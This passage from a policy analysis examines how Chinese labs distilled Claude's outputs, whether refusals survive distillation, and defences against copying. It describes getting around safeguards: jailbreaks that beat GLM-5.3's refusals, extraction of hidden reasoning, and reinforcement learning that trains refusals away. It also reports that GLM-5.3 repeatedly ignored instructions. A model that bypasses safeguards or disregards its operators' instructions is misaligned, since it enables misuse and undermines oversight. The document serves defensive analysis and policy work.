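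Lambert made the first careful estimate of the effect the day after Anthropic's February disclosure. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a company of its kind. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens of output, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That would be substantial, since the fine-tuning set for his own institute's Olmo 3 had about 20 billion. He thought it could meaningfully improve a model but did not consider it a crucial factor in what the Chinese companies could do.

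He dismisses the 150,000 exchanges both because the number is small and because DeepSeek had already built R1. Even 17,000 traces can greatly improve a student model that has never had that kind of training, but R1 was past that stage. In any case, Anthropic's later figure for DeepSeek is about eighty times as high and covers just two weeks.

Lambert expects imitation to contribute a smaller share of a model's final ability as companies do more reinforcement learning. This is his main argument, and it doesn't depend on the counts. A company can fine-tune on another model's answers to get started in an area where it is weak, but the best models then go through long reinforcement learning. The student has to generate its own attempts at that stage, so answers from Claude can't replace them. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, which fits the experiment in which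 Claude Opus 4.6 produced weaker students than DeepSeek-V3.2 did.

Anthropic partly answers this in its reports, which describe companies also using Claude for reinforcement learning, where it writes tasks and tests, grades attempts and helps build the environments in which a model practises. Lambert replies that the numbers were very small and that such grading is messy. Anthropic has since reported the practice on a larger scale at Zhipu, but without saying how much it improved Zhipu's models. Lambert has a stake in the question, because he builds open-weight models and tight rules on distillation would hurt him.

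Others share his doubts. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that a frontier model's outputs are an excellent way to start training a model to reason, especially early on, but thinks Chinese companies would not slow down much without them. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

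In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI compares distilled models with ordinary ones of similar ability. Its rough guess, from evidence it acknowledges is patchy, is that distillation can have the same effect as several times as much computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation tripled a company's effective computing power, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would perform as if it had three-tenths, which is a large gain but leaves most of the gap in place.

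The agencies draw a much stronger conclusion, that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak. Scale is good evidence that the companies valued the outputs, but a company might well collect 100 million answers because they are cheap and gain only a little from each.

The history of the gap doesn't show how much distillation contributed either. SCSP charts the best American and Chinese models on an index that Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Kimi K3 puts the lead at 5 points. Most of the narrowing came more than a year before the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.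 Earlier, uncounted copying could have contributed, and the index covers far more than programming. SCSP warns that the chart can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation.

Anthropic reports, without giving scores, that distillation in its own research brought significant gains in coding, agent work and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security, and that those that learned from a model's exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. Both results make it more plausible that the campaigns worked, but neither company's experiment measured a Chinese model.

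The sceptics' arguments may be weakest for programming. Epoch AI estimates a several-fold saving for a broad range of abilities and expects much larger savings for a company that wants only a narrow skill, and the published experiments with coding agents show big gains from a few thousand trajectories. So distillation could explain a good part of how well one particular model repairs code, even if it explains little of China's general progress. No company has published the score of a Kimi, Qwen or MiniMax model trained the same way but without Claude's outputs, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the gap the copying closed.

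## Safeguards in copied models and defences against copying

A company that trains a model on a stronger model's answers can copy the ability to attack software without copying the tendency to refuse such requests. Whether that happens depends mostly on which answers the company collects and how it trains its own model afterwards.

### Whether refusals carry over

Anthropic said in its February disclosure that copied models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley had found something close to the opposite. As they trained their models on more of ChatGPT's answers, the models gave less toxic replies to prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT did.

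Both claims can be right, because the training data differed. The Berkeley group's dialogues came from ChatGPT users and included requests that ChatGPT had refused, and a student model learns from refusals as it does from any other answer. A set of 5,000 bug repairs is unlikely to contain refusals, since nobody asked the teacher model for anything objectionable. If the teacher did refuse a few tasks, the usual filter would discard those answers, because it keeps only answers that pass tests.

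Reinforcement learning can then weaken any tendency to refuse that the student did pick up. When other attempts at the same problem pass, GRPO treats a refusal like a program that crashed and makes it less likely. This is appropriate for ordinary programming, but the effect may spread to requests that the model ought to refuse.

A developer who wanted a student model to keep its teacher's refusals would probably need little data, since students copy tone and format from very few examples. The developer can also choose which kinds of restraint to copy. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored topics.

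Some safeguards run outside the model. Developers of proprietary models use classifiers on their own servers to check requests and answers, and a student model can't inherit these separate programs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such checks and train away its refusals. For this reason, the *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats its results, which come from prompting alone, as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

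### Why coding ability matters for safety

Repairing a security flaw and exploiting it begin with the same work. To fix the function that pastes a customer's name straight into a database command, an agent has to notice that a "name" could contain a command. A careful agent also writes a script that reproduces the fault before changing anything, as the agent in the SymPy example did, and when the fault is a security flaw, that script is already a crude attack.

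Writing a serious exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take control of someone else's software, takes much more skill. CAISI measures this with ExploitBench, in which a model is given 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and scored on how powerful an attack it can build from each. The next table shows those scores alongside results from two tests of ordinary programming. One of these, PortBench, is an unpublished CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests.

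| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 21.4% |

The four models rank in the same order on PortBench and ExploitBench, which fits the idea that the two skills overlap. However, four models are too few to prove much, and a generally stronger model would do better on both.

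Zhipu (Z.ai), one of the accused companies, placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 reached 86% of Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Verified, but only 69% on PortBench and 56% on ExploitBench. A public benchmark can therefore make such a model look closer to the American ones than it is, either through contamination or because its developers trained it for that kind of task.

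### Tests of the accused companies' models

CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a user phrased the request. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, such as requests for help with sabotage, and known tricks for getting round refusals tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which allowed up to 300 turns. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

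If a student model's training data contained refusals in conversation but none in agent work, one would expect this gap between the chat requests and the exploit tasks. A simpler explanation is that Zhipu may have decided to allow exploit development because it is also a normal part of defensive security.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a similar weakness. A joint test by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated company network. Its limited ability held it back more than its safeguards did. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and none of its 41 attempts got as far as running the attacker's own code, while the most capable models did so in about 20. On the network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one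 of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

None of these tests can show that distillation caused the weak safeguards. That would require comparing the model with a version trained without the outputs of American models. A company that cares little about misuse could build an equally permissive model from its own data.

### Zhipu and the spread of hacking skill

Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the skill of Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, at writing attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, the best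 result the firm has recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Zhipu of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models during development, citing Anthropic's September threat report. That report dates Zhipu's exchanges to June and July. The timing fits the accusation, since Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and GLM-5.3 was out by mid-September. But the training tasks Zhipu collected could be repairs as easily as exploits, so the report's categories don't show how much of the material concerned attacks.

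Zhipu might not have needed to collect attacks. OpenAI's student models improved after training on coding and defensive security, and some of that skill presumably helps with offence too. Zhipu might also have got much of the improvement from reinforcement learning, because a computer can check whether an exploit works just as it can check a repair.

The Chinese government's general denial also covers Zhipu, which has defended the safeguards in GLM-5.3. According to eWeek, the company said the model rejects malicious requests and only vetted security partners get the sensitive exploit features. It also published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects.

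The safeguards on the released model seem weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. None of these techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, and acknowledge that the model can also help defenders. Safeguards on proprietary models fail too. Anthropic's threat report describes criminals and suspected state-sponsored groups using Claude in cyber operations. Anthropic could disrupt those operations because they ran on its service, but no developer can disrupt misuse this way once someone has downloaded the weights.

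How much this matters depends partly on how long defenders have before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues put the interval before a comparable open model at about five months. UK AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 trailed the best proprietary models in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If copying shortens the interval, defenders have less time to repair their software, even if the copies never catch up.

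### Account checks and detection

A developer can try to keep imitators from opening accounts. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Students, researchers and small companies therefore must prove more before they get access. Imitators can also still get access through resellers. One reseller network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

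Once accounts are in use, developers can look for signs of bulk collection. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, points out that a query from an imitator looks just like a legitimate one. A request to analyse some data carefully and explain the reasoning is ordinary, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at one narrow skill. Anthropic looks for such patterns and shares what it learns with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

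Some legitimate customers also send large volumes of repetitive requests. An insurer that runs one prompt over 50,000 claims, for example, might be questioned or have its account suspended. Customers must also accept that the developer analyses how they use the model and may pass some of that information on.

### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic has measured how much protection it gets from showing customers only summaries of Claude's reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. This 8.6-point difference suggests that reasoning matters in repository work, and it is stronger evidence than the Open-SWE-Traces comparison, which pointed the other way. The student trained on summaries still did very well, but without its score before training, one can't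 say how much of the gap to Claude either version closed.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also made the hidden text harder to extract. New Anthropic accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation with some of the latest models, and a classifier blocks requests that seem designed to make Claude reveal its reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

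In October, Anthropic reported early evidence from its own service that its new methods had cut the number of "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" by about 90% to 99% (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

This measures how much data imitators collected, not how much ability they copied. The two can differ a lot because, as the SWE-smith results suggest, a student learns the most from its first examples. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges also fell by 99%, the remaining 1.5 million would make about 43,000 short agent sessions, more than eight times as many as SWE-smith's final student trained on. The figure is also little evidence about the answers and commands that Claude still shows to customers, and Anthropic can only count extraction that it has noticed.

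The same defences cause problems for ordinary users. Some developers have to rewrite software that edited earlier messages. The classifier wrongly blocks under 0.1% of legitimate requests, but an agent makes many requests in a session. If the rate were 0.1% and the errors were independent, about 3% of 35-request sessions would have at least one wrongful block. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that such safeguards block. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that a legitimate customer can therefore pay for a request and get no answer.

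O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all. Customers pay for those tokens, and a strange line of reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders. A customer who can't read it may notice only after the agent has deleted something. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes customers less safe, whether or not anyone is trying to copy the model.

The defences cost the developer money as well. According to 许, Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who wanted to buy trillions of tokens. It acknowledged that doing nothing would be easier, and urged other companies to adopt similar defences so that distillers don't move to a less protected model.

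### Altering the answers

A developer could also change the answers so that a student learns less from them. Jiang tested nine versions of this defence with two open-weight Qwen models, a teacher with 14 billion weights and a student with 7 billion. Each version altered the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts, 3,000 of them about programming, and the student then trained on the altered answers. The table shows the strongest version of each of three defences.

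| Defence | Competition mathematics | HumanEval+ | General chat, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 69.4% | little change | little change |
| 30% of answers are deliberately wrong | little change | 93.9% | 7.63 |
| Only the final answer, no reasoning | 31.4% | little change | little change |

Of the 27 combinations of defence and benchmark, only removing the reasoning in mathematics had a large effect. Jiang concludes that defences that act on outputs alone are generally insufficient. These imitators also did not try to beat the defences. They asked each question once and kept every answer, so an imitator that checked its data would presumably do at least as well.

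It is less surprising that wrong answers failed as a defence given the experiments in which student models learned almost as much from incorrect solutions as from correct ones. Programming is especially hard to protect in this way because the program is what the customer pays for. A mathematics tutor could in principle return only the final answer, but a coding assistant has to return the code.

The study probably exaggerates how completely the defences fail. Jiang divides the score of a student trained on altered answers by the score of one trained on unaltered answers, without first subtracting the student's score before training. If a student would score 88% before training and 91% after it, even a defence that blocked all of that gain would lower the ratio only to 0.97. HumanEval+ is also too easy to show much about a capable student, and the teacher did not write the long reasoning traces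 that help with contest problems.

Altered answers harm ordinary users most directly. A service that deliberately gave wrong answers to 30% of requests would be useless for most work, and a 5% rate would be intolerable in medicine or accounting. Paraphrasing is milder, but it adds a delay and may introduce mistakes. Cutting off answers after 512 tokens, another of Jiang's defences, would leave many programs unfinished.

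In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that some defences that seem effective immediately after distillation lose their effect once the student model trains further.

### Marks that reveal a copy

A watermark can help a developer prove that its model was copied, though it doesn't prevent copying. The developer secretly divides the possible tokens into two lists and has the model slightly favour one of them. Individual answers look normal, but another model trained on enough of the marked text may pick up the same preference, which the developer can test for.

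Suppose that half the tokens in ordinary text come from the favoured list, and that a suspected student uses it for 52% of 10,000 tokens. If the choices are independent, the share would typically vary by about 0.5 percentage points by chance. An excess of 2 points is four times that, and would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests. Code is harder to mark than prose because the rules of the programming language often leave only one sensible next token.

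Jiang lists watermarking among the more promising directions, but did not test it. A slight preference for certain words does users little harm, though a strong one would make the model choose worse words. The greater risk is a false accusation, because a company that never queried the teacher could have trained on web pages containing marked answers.

### Contracts and the law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. The LessWrong post *how to catch a distilled model*, published in 2026, points out that these bans were contractual, because no law specifically prohibited distillation at the time. A contract binds only those who agreed to it. It is of little use against someone who collects answers that others have posted, or against a foreign company that bought access through a reseller under false names.

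Honest customers follow the terms, as the OctoPack researchers did. A start-up that builds its product on a proprietary model also has to worry that a model it trains later might count as a competitor.

Other American laws may cover part of the conduct, such as opening accounts by fraud, but they are poorly suited to addressing the copying itself. Copyright protects the work of human authors, so a developer would struggle to claim it in answers that its model wrote. In November 2026, two House committees called for a law to punish illicit extraction. Such a law would need to distinguish large covert campaigns from the small experiments that universities publish and from the work of open-model developers such as Lambert's institute.

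Punishing the original copier would not take the copied abilities out of circulation. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has built a teacher's abilities into its own model, others can freely distil from that model. If its weights are public, they don't even need an account, which someone could check or close.
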